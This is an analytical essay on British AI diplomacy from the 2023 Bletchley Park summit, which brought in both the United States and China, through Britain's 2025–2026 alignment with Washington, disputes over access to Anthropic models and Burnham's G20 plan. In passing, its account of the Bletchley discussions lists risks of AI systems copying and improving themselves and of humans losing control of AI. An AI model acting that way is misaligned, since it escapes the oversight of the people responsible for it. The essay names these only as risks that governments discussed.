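# Britain's move from convening China to aligning with Washington on AI

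## What Britain did at Bletchley Park and what convening across blocs means

On 1 and 2 November 2023 the British government hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It was the first international summit on the dangers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), about 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society took part. The United States and China both sent senior officials and, along with 26 other countries and the European Union, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding statement on the risks of frontier AI.

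Britain has since moved closer to Washington. In 2025 it joined the United States in declining to sign the declaration from a later summit in Paris, renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and signed a technology deal with the Americans. In 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered Britain as an "honest broker", a go-between that both sides trust. He wants Britain to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, to secure an AI agreement. Krasodomski (2026) points out in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that this plan needs the support of both the United States and China.

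Some observers think Britain threw away a role that few other countries could play. Others think it was right to side with Washington, and a third group thinks it can stay close to Washington and still bring China in. All of them use Bletchley as the point of comparison. Britain did get both superpowers into one room on the first day, as is usually said, but it is less clear whether it did so on the second.

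### Why Sunak invited China

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had originally described the summit as open to "like-minded" countries, but on 19 September 2023 his foreign secretary, James Cleverly, confirmed that China was invited. The timing was awkward because the public had just learned of a parliamentary researcher's arrest under the Official Secrets Act. When reporters asked whether China now counted as like-minded, Sunak's spokesman called it an authoritarian country and a "significant challenge", and said Britain would engage with it only where that served the British public (Hughes, 2023, *China invited to Sunak's AI summit despite Westminster spy row*).

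Ministers gave much the same reason each time. In a written answer of 17 October (UK Parliament, *China*, 2023), the technology department told an MP that Britain could not protect its public from AI risks such as biological attacks and cyber-attacks while excluding one of the leading AI nations. A week later, in the speech that set out his plans, Sunak said that a serious strategy meant "at least trying to engage all of the world's leading AI powers" (*Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). He went ahead despite the objection of his predecessor, Liz Truss.

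The offer to China had limits from the start. Jonathan Berry, the minister for AI, said the summit would cover safety and leave out innovation, "which we would not want to share with anybody but our allies" (City AM, *UK minister*). The government invited China to discuss shared dangers while still regarding it as a threat.

Sunak also believed that the time to act was limited, and that Britain was small and nimble enough to use it when other AI powers could not. Matt Clifford, who prepared the summit as Sunak's representative, or "sherpa", later described this thinking to Schneider in *Matt Clifford*, an interview for the publication ChinaTalk. Clifford went to Beijing with some of the summit team and found the Chinese side easier to persuade than expected. At the Beijing Academy of AI, his hosts presented a list of risks much like the Western one, including AI systems copying and improving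 themselves or helping with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

Even so, China's attendance was still uncertain. On 17 October the United States tightened its controls on selling advanced AI chips to China. Thirteen days later, Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) judged that Beijing had accepted the invitation but was keeping open the option of withdrawing at the last minute.

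### The first day and the Declaration

China sent a delegation led by Wu Zhaohui, its vice-minister of science and technology. Reuters reported that he would bring people from the foreign ministry, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the technology companies Alibaba and Tencent. For the United States, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo spoke on the first day and Vice-President Kamala Harris joined the leaders on the second.

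Raimondo and Wu shared a stage at the opening session. Raimondo said that nations compete vigorously, but "we can and must search for global solutions to global problems" (*Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*, 2023). Wu also called for cooperation, but he included some pointed remarks. He defended the open release of AI models and said that all nations have the right to develop and use the technology. In *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023), Bill Drexel, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, took the remark about rights as a reference to the chip controls. He thought anyone who saw the two countries coming together had missed the larger picture, since Washington had declared "something close to economic war" on China over AI.

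Later that day the governments published their joint text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They agreed mainly on what the risks are. The declaration says frontier AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", through misuse or loss of human control, and that cybersecurity and biotechnology are particular concerns. It says governments should address the risks together because many of them cross borders, and that the companies building the most powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, including by testing them.

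The governments then agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks. Each would develop its own policies in response, "collaborating as appropriate" and accepting that approaches may differ by country.

The declaration binds no one. The governments affirm, resolve, encourage and welcome, and the qualifiers "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" appear five times in a fairly short document. It provides for no inspections or penalties, and it imposes no duty to report and no limit on what a company may build. The only date for future action is in the last sentence, where the governments look forward to meeting again in 2024. The document lists the countries represented but has no signature block, although Sunak and most reporters spoke of countries having signed it.

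Opinions at the time differed on how much this was worth. Cuéllar (2023), the president of the Carnegie Endowment, called the summit a "major diplomatic breakthrough". Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, liked the summit but found its agreements "relatively thin on detail", in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. Both judgements can be right, because the Declaration was new for the range of countries that agreed to it, and its mild wording was one of the concessions needed to bring them together.

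### The second day

The phrase "like-minded" returned on 2 November, when Sunak chaired what the British government called a small group of like-minded senior representatives, including Harris and European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen. Britain did not list China among the participants, and Wu was missing from the public handshakes and the group photograph.

It is less clear whether he was also missing from the room. The next day China's science ministry said that Wu had attended a ministerial meeting on the Thursday, according to Reuters' *China took part in leaders' AI meeting* (2023). When reporters asked why he had not appeared in public, the ministry told them to ask the British, who declined to discuss individual countries. A government photograph shows Wu at Bletchley that Thursday in a bilateral meeting with the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan. The evidence supports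 the claim that Britain kept China out of the second day's public gathering, but not that China had gone home or that Britain had shut it out of everything.

Reuters offered several possible explanations. The deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, had said beforehand that like-minded countries would hold some sessions in which "it might not be appropriate for China to join". Wu was also junior to the other people in the photograph. The most important reason may have been that China did not back the agreement reached that day.

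That agreement was about testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the parties as ten countries, the European Union, and a group of AI developers that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The governments planned to have new models tested for dangers to national security and society, before and after release, and to share results where they safely could. They would work with "other governments with aligned interests". The companies agreed to cooperate. Like the Declaration, the agreement was voluntary, as Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) noted, but it was far more practical. No Chinese company was on the list, although Alibaba and Tencent were due to be in Wu's delegation.

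Clifford told Schneider that Britain had planned it this way. Bletchley had a global layer, which the organisers always expected to be "thin", and a layer within the West that was "quite thick and getting thicker". Britain was already an American ally, not a neutral party, when it hosted the summit in 2023. It opened one part to China and limited the part with practical consequences to its allies.

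### What Washington thought of China's presence

The evidence is poor on whether Britain invited China on its own judgement or could do so only because Washington allowed it. If Britain needed Washington's permission, Bletchley was weak evidence of British independence, and closeness to Washington may be a condition of convening anybody. Britain had more to lose later if it acted on its own judgement.

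Martin wrote that Sunak made "a very big call" in inviting China and "presumably" secured American consent for it. Martin knew Whitehall well, but he was guessing about the consent. In September 2023 the Chinese state newspaper China Daily complained that Washington objected to any meaningful Chinese role, and that London was therefore talking about having China there only "in some capacity". It told the Sunak government to "show some backbone". China Daily had an obvious interest in portraying Britain as America's subordinate, but Britain was hedging about the terms at that point. Dowden told the Financial Times that the government was still "working through" the nature of China's participation, and China eventually got a smaller role than the allies.

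American conduct is better evidence than either of these. Washington sent its vice-president and its commerce secretary, had the commerce secretary share a stage with Wu, and agreed to the same text as Beijing. It was also willing to talk to China about AI without British help. President Biden and President Xi met at Woodside in California later that month, and in May 2024 their officials followed up in Geneva with talks on AI risk and safety, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024). The administration is therefore unlikely to have opposed all discussion of AI safety with Beijing. It may well have opposed giving China a full seat, and the chip controls two weeks before the summit show that its goodwill was limited.

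"Consent" can also mean two things here. The first is permission, which London would seek before sending the invitation, and the only evidence for that is Martin's presumption. The second is willingness to attend once China is coming. Bletchley plainly depended on American consent in this weaker sense, since a summit without the Americans would have meant little, and it depended on Chinese consent in the same way.

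### The AI Safety Institute and the start of the summit series

Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in his speech of 26 October and launched it at the summit. He argued that only the companies building AI were testing it for dangers, and that they should not be "marking their own homework". He wanted the state to learn to examine the models itself before legislating, arguing that nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not understand.

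AISI was a testing and research body with no regulatory powers, and it relied on AI companies to agree to give it access. It built on a £100 million government taskforce, and its remit ran from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the loss of human control over AI. Its first milestone was to prepare an evaluation process for the next generation of models, including those due out in 2024. The United States announced a sister institute the same week (later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI), and the two governments intended the institutes to work together. AISI was therefore aligned with the Western countries at Bletchley from its first week, though Sunak also promised to make its work available to the world.

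The other two products of the summit did include China. The first was a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI, which Sunak modelled on the work of the UN's climate science panel. In his closing statement, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) said that every country present had committed to nominate experts and that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would chair the work. The second was a series of further summits. South Korea and France agreed to host the next two in 2024, though France's slipped to February 2025.

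### Four tests of convening capacity

Convening capacity is a state's ability to get rival powers to attend, sign, stay in the follow-up work, and accept that state as host or chair. It is scarce only when the guests belong to different blocs, meaning groups of states that coordinate policy around one major power, here the United States or China. Bringing Canada, Germany and Japan together to discuss AI was not difficult in 2023. A contributor to RUSI's *Countdown to the AI Safety Summit* listed the G7, the Council of Europe and the Global Partnership on AI as places where like-minded countries were already discussing AI without China.

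The four abilities do not always occur together. A government can attend but refuse to sign, or sign and then never take part again. Bletchley did better on some of the four than on others.

Britain passed the test of attendance at Bletchley Park. The United States sent its vice-president and China sent a vice-minister, and representatives of both countries spoke in public on the first day. The gap in rank and the confusion over the second day weaken the achievement somewhat, but Britain still got an American cabinet member and a Chinese vice-minister onto one platform a fortnight after new American chip controls.

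Signature means that both powers publicly agree to the same text. Bletchley passed this test too, but the text was so soft that signing it committed them to very little. Schneider suggested to Clifford that Bletchley had been an easy case, because acknowledging a problem is much easier than accepting limits, and Clifford thought that was fair. The testing plan, the one document at Bletchley with practical content, had no Chinese name on it. Any later agreement should be judged by how much it requires of its signatories as well as by who they are.

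When the Bletchley summit ended on 2 November 2023, it was too early to judge whether China would keep participating. China had accepted a role in the scientific report but none in the testing work, so the summit itself deserves credit, at most, for keeping further participation possible. The outcome depends on China's part in what followed, including the Seoul summit, the international network of AI institutes launched there without China, and the International AI Safety Report.

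Acceptance of the host is the hardest to judge, because governments seldom say whom they trust. Beijing accepted Britain enough to attend, speak and agree to a report that a British ministry commissioned, even as its state press accused Britain of taking orders from Washington. When Britain kept the Chinese delegate out of the photograph, Beijing made no public protest beyond letting it be known that he had been there. Washington also accepted Britain, but on the eve of the summit it published a detailed AI policy of its own, which some of the press described as upstaging Sunak. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government wrote that others had "humoured as much as embraced" Britain's claim to lead, and that its influence might already have peaked. Britain seems to deserve a qualified pass, since both powers accepted it as host of one two-day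 meeting with a modest agenda. Bletchley did not test whether they would accept it as chair of a negotiation, which the G20 plan would require.

Bletchley's timing also makes it harder to use as a yardstick. Clifford, who had every reason to present the summit as a success, thought China had engaged partly because it felt far behind in AI, with the American chip controls apparently working. Chinese confidence recovered within months, and he doubted that even the thin Declaration would have been possible if the summit had been held in May 2024, though he allowed that he might be too pessimistic. If he is right, some of the credit for 2023 belongs to timing, and a worse result later would not by itself prove that British choices were to blame.

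### From Bletchley to the G20 plan

Observers agree on the order of the events below but disagree about whether they amount to a "drift" towards Washington.

- **November 2023:** Britain hosts the Bletchley summit, and the United States and China both agree to the Declaration.
- **May 2024:** South Korea hosts the second summit, in Seoul.
- **July 2024:** Keir Starmer replaces Sunak as prime minister after a general election.
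- **February 2025:** France hosts the Paris summit, where about 60 parties including China sign a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, and Britain and the United States do not.
- **February 2025:** Britain renames the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.
- **18 September 2025:** Britain and the United States sign the Technology Prosperity Deal, a non-binding memorandum on AI, nuclear and quantum technology.
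- **February 2026:** India hosts the fourth summit, in New Delhi.
- **July 2026:** Andy Burnham becomes prime minister.
- **September 2026:** Burnham pitches Britain as an honest broker for a global AI agreement, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reports.
- **30 November 2026:** Burnham proposes the Manchester Compact for the 2027 G20 presidency, with human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

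## The case that Britain gave up a role few others could play

Critics of Britain's recent record think it earned something unusual at Bletchley Park and threw it away in 2025. Their case rests on four claims:

1. Bletchley gave Britain a standing in AI diplomacy that money could not buy.
2. Britain had that standing because other governments saw it judging for itself.
3. Its choices in 2025 made it look like Washington's follower.
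4. Other states, China among them, therefore had less reason to accept its invitations.

Hardly anyone has argued all four claims in print. Many people hold one or two of them, but the claim about China, which matters most here, has very few named supporters.

### Who holds which claim

The clearest description of the role dates from before 2025. In *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, Singer (2024) wrote that Britain had been well placed to use its convening power "to serve as a bridge between Washington and Beijing". He thought inviting China had been politically hard but correct, and he reported that Chinese leaders now repeatedly praised Bletchley. He wanted the foreign secretary, David Lammy, to build on this in Beijing that month, for instance by seeking agreements on preparing for AI emergencies. The paper is good evidence that Britain had this role, but Singer wrote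 it four months before the Paris summit, so it can't show that Britain later gave the role up or that anything was lost as a result.

The best-known complaint about Britain's refusal to sign the Paris statement was about its leadership on AI safety. On 11 February 2025, the day Britain declined to sign, Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact said the refusal put at risk the "hard-won credibility" Britain had built as a leader on AI that people can trust. The rest of his remarks, in Full Fact's *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025), are about misinformation and about leaving technology companies to decide how to handle it. The press release mentions China once, in a list of countries that signed. A country can lose its leadership on safety and still be able to bring rivals together, or the reverse.

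Much of the other criticism also does not claim that Britain used to connect the two blocs and no longer can. Pinsent Masons' *Paris AI summit signals pivot from safety to adoption*, a law firm's analysis, came a little closer when it warned that people might see the refusal as damaging Britain's "leading role on AI collaboration", but it did not mention relations with Beijing. In April 2025 the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones asked ministers whether they were "going backwards" after Bletchley and Seoul, but he was asking about a future AI bill, according to the copy of the Lords record in Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2025). Another speaker in the Lords, quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), came nearer to the claim without making it, counting the unsigned declaration among the discouraging signs for a global agreement on superintelligence.

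*The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (Rachovitsa, 2025) makes the fullest academic case that Britain changed course. Rachovitsa, a human rights lawyer at the University of Nottingham, credits Britain with the summits, the scientific report and the model for national testing institutes. She argues that in 2025 it turned from safety towards American priorities and left "a serious gap in international policymaking". She means a gap in research on social and other harms, work that the British and American governments no longer favour. She does not say that Britain lost a role as a go-between with China.

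Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh comes closest to making the bridging argument. In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, written soon after that summit, he suggested that states with strong technology policy expertise and "good relations with both China and the West" could help the two sides agree on risks. By that standard, a state that damages its relations with either side no longer qualifies. His example was Singapore, which had done similar work on cybersecurity. He did not apply the standard to Britain, but he commended both Britain and France for getting the Americans and the Chinese to their summits and hoped others could build on that.

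Chinese scholars do not seem to have made the argument either. In June 2026, Shaoshan Liu was still urging Britain and China to work together on AI in *China-UK cooperation vital in ensuring the AI era puts people first*, an opinion article for the South China Morning Post (Liu, 2026). British specialists have also continued to treat the role as available. The British Foreign Policy Group's *Expert roundtable* describes a December 2025 meeting with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. The meeting drew on Tiffany Perry's research into how Britain could help defuse an AI crisis between the United States and China, and what it would have to prepare first. The research's sponsors probably did not think the events of the previous ten months had ruled out such a role.

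The argument that Britain lost its role as a bridge is mostly an inference that combines Singer's account of what Britain had with Rachovitsa's account of how Britain changed. It may still be correct, but each step needs its own evidence.

### Did Bletchley give Britain standing that money could not buy?

Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) credits the AI Security Institute (AISI) with giving Britain "international standing that capital cannot buy". This complicates the case that Britain gave up a role few others could play, for two reasons. Chatham House used the present tense in July 2026, well over a year after the Paris summit and the institute's renaming, so it plainly thought Britain still had that standing. The standing it described also comes from the institute's technical skill, and a government may want AISI's advice on testing a model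 without wanting Britain to chair a negotiation.

Events in 2026 support the distinction. After AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos model that April, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said many countries were "extremely interested in working with us". Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that she meant states such as France, Germany and Canada. This is evidence against a general collapse of British standing, but all three are American allies, so it is only weak evidence about Britain's standing with Beijing.

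Some observers doubt that Bletchley gave Britain much standing in the first place. A writer for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, dismissed the outcome as a "jumbled collection of commonplace platitudes", and ITPro ran an article titled *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides*. Critics of Britain's later record can concede most of this, because the rare achievement in 2023 was getting both the United States and China to attend. Their acceptance of even a thin text shows that they accepted Britain as host.

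A newer and more damaging objection is that keeping more distance from Washington might have put Britain's AI testing work at risk. In September 2026 Dacombe (2026), in *Britain can't ban its way to AI power*, discussed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had not offered AISI access to its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1. She described the institute's earlier access as a kind of patronage that depended on the goodwill of American companies and, officials now suspected, of the American government. If she is right, Americans could withdraw access that Britain had no way to buy, and the critics would have to explain how Britain could have avoided that risk.

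### Did the standing come from independence?

Everyone at the Bletchley summit knew that Britain, the host, was an American ally. Bloomberg News' *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) reported that Washington did not want to cede much leadership on AI to its "close ally". Chatham House says that British technology policy has put the relationship with Washington first, almost by reflex, for two decades. China still attended, so on this evidence independence, at least in the sense of distance from the United States, was not what persuaded Beijing.

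The critics can answer that an ally can judge for itself without being neutral. Sunak invited China over objections in his own party, and a commentator in the South China Morning Post wrote that November that inviting China "despite objections" was a clear sign of progress. The Bloomberg report also supports the critics, since Washington would have had little reason to guard its lead against a country that only followed. The reply is reasonable, but if London did clear the invitation with Washington first, its independence was partly for show.

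A simpler explanation is that Britain was prominent because it went first. It held the first summit on frontier AI and set up the first government institute to test it. Singer's own evidence fits this explanation, since he points out that other countries copied the institute and that South Korea and France organised summits on the British model. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, lists Germany, Brazil, Israel and China among the countries that have since set up their own institutes. As other countries followed, some of Britain's prominence would have faded by 2026 whatever it did in Paris.

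Going first does not fully explain Britain's role, because a first summit could easily have left China out, but it does weaken the claim that few others could play that role. France got both China and the United States to Paris fifteen months later and obtained China's signature, though not America's. In September 2026 Norway and Finland launched an initiative for international control of AI, and Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham*, a Norwegian report, says more than 20 countries joined it, including Germany, Canada and Ireland. The participation of those three countries does not show that the initiative could bring in China, so it rivals Britain's leadership more than its ability to convene both powers. Britain is still unusual in combining a strong testing institute with a record of hosting both sides, though Singapore and France each have a claim to part of that.

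### Did 2025 make Britain look like Washington's follower?

Most of the critics' evidence concerns Britain's alignment with Washington. Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign at Paris, renamed its institute within days, and signed the technology deal in September. Kirkwood (2025) titled her piece on the deal *'Tech Prosperity Deal' Binds UK to US AI Dominance Strategy*. Rachovitsa reports that the two governments also jointly proposed renaming the international network of AI institutes, but the other members refused. Days before Andy Burnham took office in July 2026, British diplomats sought to reassure Trump officials that he would not target American technology firms, according to PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026).

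The government denied the charge over Paris. "This isn't about the US," a spokesperson told the BBC, and ministers said the text was too vague on global governance and too weak on national security. Twycross (2025), a minister in the Lords, pointed out in a letter to another peer that Britain had signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, several other countries from the Bletchley process also refused to sign. One missing signature on a non-binding statement is weak evidence, and Pinsent Masons thought the refusal might be more a signal to markets and trade partners than a major shift in policy.

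That last point helps Britain less than it seems to, because the critics' claim is about how Britain looked. If London meant the refusal as a signal to Washington, it could not stop Beijing from noticing it too.

Britain's motives were mixed. *Expert Comment*, a University of Oxford response to the summit by Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, attributed the refusal both to strategic alignment with the United States and to an older British preference for lighter regulation than the EU's. In September 2024, AEI's *The UK's AI Policy Pivot* asked whether the new Labour government was stepping back from leadership on AI safety. Joe Biden was still president then, so a desire to please Trump cannot explain any such change. But a foreign government that saw Britain and the United States refuse the same document would have had no particular reason to work out which British motive came first.

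Britain's conduct outside AI diplomacy is the hardest to square with the label "follower". Chatham House notes that Britain kept its digital services tax under American pressure and tightened its online rules. In June 2026 it banned under-16s from social media, which drew a warning from the US Embassy about the burden on American firms. Britain did not simply follow Washington in AI testing either. Rachovitsa records that Britain helped to lead the network's second and third joint testing exercises, while the United States stayed out.

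By October 2026, however, *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) was citing reports that Burnham's government was willing to discuss the tax with Washington. Britain followed Washington on the most visible questions of AI diplomacy in 2025 but resisted it, with some signs of wavering, on tax and online safety. An invitation to an AI summit is a matter of AI diplomacy, so the critics' third claim holds up reasonably well as a claim about appearances.

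### Did other states have less reason to come?

This is the weakest part of the critics' argument, because it depends on how other governments, above all China's, reasoned. No Chinese official or scholar seems to have given Britain's alignment as a reason for staying away, so the critics are inferring what Beijing concluded.

Another explanation for any cooling is that the United States and China may decide whether to cooperate according to their own interests, whoever invites them. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a crisis, rather than a better host, might lead to global coordination. Matt Clifford's account of Bletchley also fits this explanation, since he thought China had engaged partly because it felt behind. If those interests are decisive, even a fully independent Britain would have met the same refusals after 2025.

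Britain's alignment with Washington is also a weak reason for Beijing to prefer another host, because most of the alternatives are aligned too. Brookings describes alignment with frameworks that Washington convenes as the default for middle powers, meaning states with real influence that cannot set terms for the largest ones. Japan, South Korea and the European Union have all joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains, the EU after initial French opposition.

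The critics' best reply is the narrower claim that Britain's conduct made China somewhat less willing to deal with it, and that this could matter in a close case. A trusted go-between is useful when each superpower might be willing to talk but does not want to ask first, as in the kind of crisis that Perry studied. If both badly want to talk, they can do so directly, and if neither does, no host can help. Any reduction in Britain's ability to act as a go-between would be real but very hard to observe before a crisis.

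### What the argument predicts

If Britain gave up its role in 2025, China should have taken less part afterwards in the forums that Britain runs or helped to found. That decline would support the critics' case if China kept sending senior people to forums that other countries host, but not if it withdrew from those too, because relations might have cooled everywhere. Staying in both would also count against the critics. Chinese officials might also stop praising Bletchley, or begin to cite Britain's alignment with Washington when they decline invitations.

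The G20 summit in Manchester will offer a later test of the critics' case. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, gives its date as November 2027, though he warns that Burnham's timetable for AI safeguards could shift. China's attendance would be evidence of almost nothing, since China belongs to the G20 and would normally attend whoever held the chair. But if China let Britain draft the AI text, sent experts to the preparatory meetings, and accepted wording with some practical obligation, that would count heavily against the critics. The best evidence for them would be China rejecting a British draft and then accepting similar terms from another chair. A refusal by both Washington and Beijing would suggest that the superpowers were acting on their own interests, while a refusal by Washington alone would raise the separate question of what Britain had gained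 from its closeness to the United States.

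## The case for siding with Washington

Supporters of Britain's alignment with Washington argue that American companies build most frontier models, so closeness to the United States brings access, investment and influence that hosting summits cannot. They also argue that Britain loses little by siding with Washington, because Beijing gives up nothing by signing an AI declaration. A person can hold either view without the other. Sunak valued the American alliance and still invited China to Bletchley, and Liz Truss's objection to the invitation was about China, not access to American models.

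### Mandelson's technology alliance

Peter Mandelson, Britain's ambassador to Washington, gave the fullest statement of the argument from benefit on 27 May 2025, three months after Britain declined to sign in Paris. In *Renewing the Transatlantic Alliance*, a lecture at the Atlantic Council think tank, he said there was "nothing in this world I fear more" than China winning the technology race. He thought China a far more formidable rival than the Soviet Union had been. He argued that Britain and the United States were the only Western countries with trillion-dollar technology sectors and universities to match. He wanted them to combine forces, with AI as "the spearpoint of that collaboration", and to avoid regulating it too heavily.

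Mandelson did not mention Bletchley, and his premise gives little support to its approach. If a Chinese victory is the worst outcome, an agreement that restrains both sides is attractive only when it leaves the West ahead.

Mandelson had made much of this case a few weeks after Starmer's February visit to the White House, in The Hill's *Tech partnership can make US, UK economies great again*. He complained that many governments dwelt on AI's dangers and too few on its benefits. He modelled his proposed "full spectrum technology partnership" on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, and the 1962 talks that led America to sell Britain Polaris nuclear missiles. On 6 September 2025, twelve days before the two governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, he gave another lecture at the Ditchley Foundation, a charity concerned with transatlantic relations. He called the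 American partnership "indispensable to the functioning of our nation" and said Britain could use its freedom from EU law to attract more American investment, according to The Independent's *UK cannot take US special relationship for granted, Mandelson warns*. He argued that only Washington had the resources and determination to rival Beijing (West Midlands News' *Mandelson pushes UK-US tech pact*).

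Ministers have put the case in terms of growth and security. The UK government's *Interim government response to the AI Champions' AI adoption plans* cites an OECD estimate that AI adoption could raise annual productivity growth by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points, worth £55 billion to £140 billion to the economy by 2030. Because those gains would come from businesses and public services using AI, they are a good reason to want reliable access to the best models, but they don't show that Britain must follow American diplomacy to get it.

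The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in June 2026 that the central question for British defence was "a question of our AI capability", because drones, counter-drone systems and cyber-defence now use the most capable models. The United States had just cut Britain off from two of those models.

### Where else Britain could turn

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Andy Burnham's team wanted to move away from a "US-centric" AI strategy, which they blamed on Mandelson. Peter Franklin, a former Conservative-era policy adviser writing in UnHerd (2026), asked whom they wanted to pivot to. By his figures, the United States and China together account for about 90% of the world's computing power and 75% of AI investment. Of the most important models of 2024, 40 came from America, 15 from China and three from all of Europe. He argued that money and expertise for British AI would have to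 come from somewhere, and that the Chinese Communist Party ultimately controls most of the alternatives to the American companies.

As an argument about suppliers, this is hard to answer. The main exception is open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. A foreign government can't easily switch off a model that Britain already runs itself. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that Singapore's national AI programme builds on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from China's Alibaba. But the best open models are less capable than the leading closed ones, and Chinese models also raise security concerns.

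The case for siding with Washington is much weaker as an argument about diplomacy, because Britain can buy American models and still invite China to a summit, as it did in 2023. Burnham's advisers wanted to reduce dependence on the United States "in some way", a goal that Manthorpe described as "yet to be defined" in *Andy Burnham’s AI Question*, but they had not proposed a turn to Beijing. Stan (2026) reported in *'Rise to this moment'* that Burnham used a UN speech in September both to announce an AI defence partnership with Washington and to promote global rules that Trump rejects.

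UnHerd later criticised Burnham more for his lack of interest in AI than for his choice of ally. In *Analogue Andy doesn’t get AI*, Ough (2026) complained that the prime minister had broken up the technology department and noticed AI's importance only after four months in office. Ough listed Sunak's summit among the signs that earlier prime ministers had taken the subject seriously, so it is possible to criticise Burnham without thinking that convening was a waste of time.

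### Whether alignment brings access

The clearest test came on 12 June 2026, when the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to stop every foreign national from using its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the order covered foreign governments too. Anthropic had no quick way to sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

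By then Britain had stood with Washington in Paris and signed the technology deal, which Key (2026), in *What Trump’s Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, described as "still on ice". Starmer's government spent the weekend asking the White House for an exemption. One anonymous source close to Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*, and events bore this out. Key concluded that there is "no exception for best friends". The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, less than three weeks after imposing them (Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026)), but it lifted them generally, with no special arrangement for Britain.

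Supporters of alignment could answer that Britain had not aligned enough. When Anthropic later withheld another model from British testers, the lawyer Preston Byrne suggested that Britain might get American software earlier if it were not "the global leader in censorship", meaning its regulation of online speech. Britain had resisted Washington on online safety and on its digital services tax. But Lutnick's order applied to every foreign country, and even to Anthropic's foreign staff, so further concessions would probably not have exempted Britain.

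A better defence is that future restrictions may be more selective. *Europe 2031*, a report by European researchers and investors that Key discusses, imagines the United States giving countries different levels of access according to how closely they are allied to it. Britain gets the top level because it belongs to Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing group of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Most of Europe gets the second. The scenario is plausible, but Britain was already in Five Eyes when it invited China to Bletchley. If its advantage comes from decades of sharing intelligence, Britain does not obviously have to stop hosting both sides to keep it.

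The rival explanation for Britain's access is AISI's skill at testing. Cavanaugh and Singer's *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (July 2026) says AISI was so trusted that it was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models that year. It also credits AISI with the growth of a British AI-testing industry employing more than 12,500 people. If this is right, much of the benefit that Mandelson attributed to the alliance comes from British technical work.

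AISI's skill at testing has not been enough to secure access to new models either. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that in September the White House asked the two companies to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. AISI had not become worse at testing since the spring. An American official explained the request by saying "they're American companies". AISI's expertise gives companies a reason to offer Britain their models, but they may also need Washington's permission, which Britain's diplomatic support has not reliably secured.

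The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 only that September, after months of talks, while AISI had tested an earlier Mythos model in April. The EU is less closely aligned with Washington than Britain is, but its agency also lacks AISI's specialism in AI, so the comparison does not show whether alignment or expertise explains Britain's earlier access.

### Whether dependence buys influence

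Mandelson himself did not think dependence or loyalty was enough to earn Britain a hearing in Washington. He told the Atlantic Council that Britain must become "less dependent on America, while remaining inseparably linked". He warned against complacency at Ditchley, because future administrations might not value the relationship as Britain does, and said Britain had to show American politicians what they gained from it.

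The nuclear history he liked to cite supports the caution. The United States cut Britain off from nuclear cooperation in 1946, soon after the two had built the bomb together, and resumed it in full only in 1958, after Britain had tested its own hydrogen bomb. Polaris is also a poor model because it was a formal agreement to sell Britain a particular weapon that would last for decades, while companies replace frontier AI models every few months and the Technology Prosperity Deal binds neither government. Britain may therefore have to win access again with each release.

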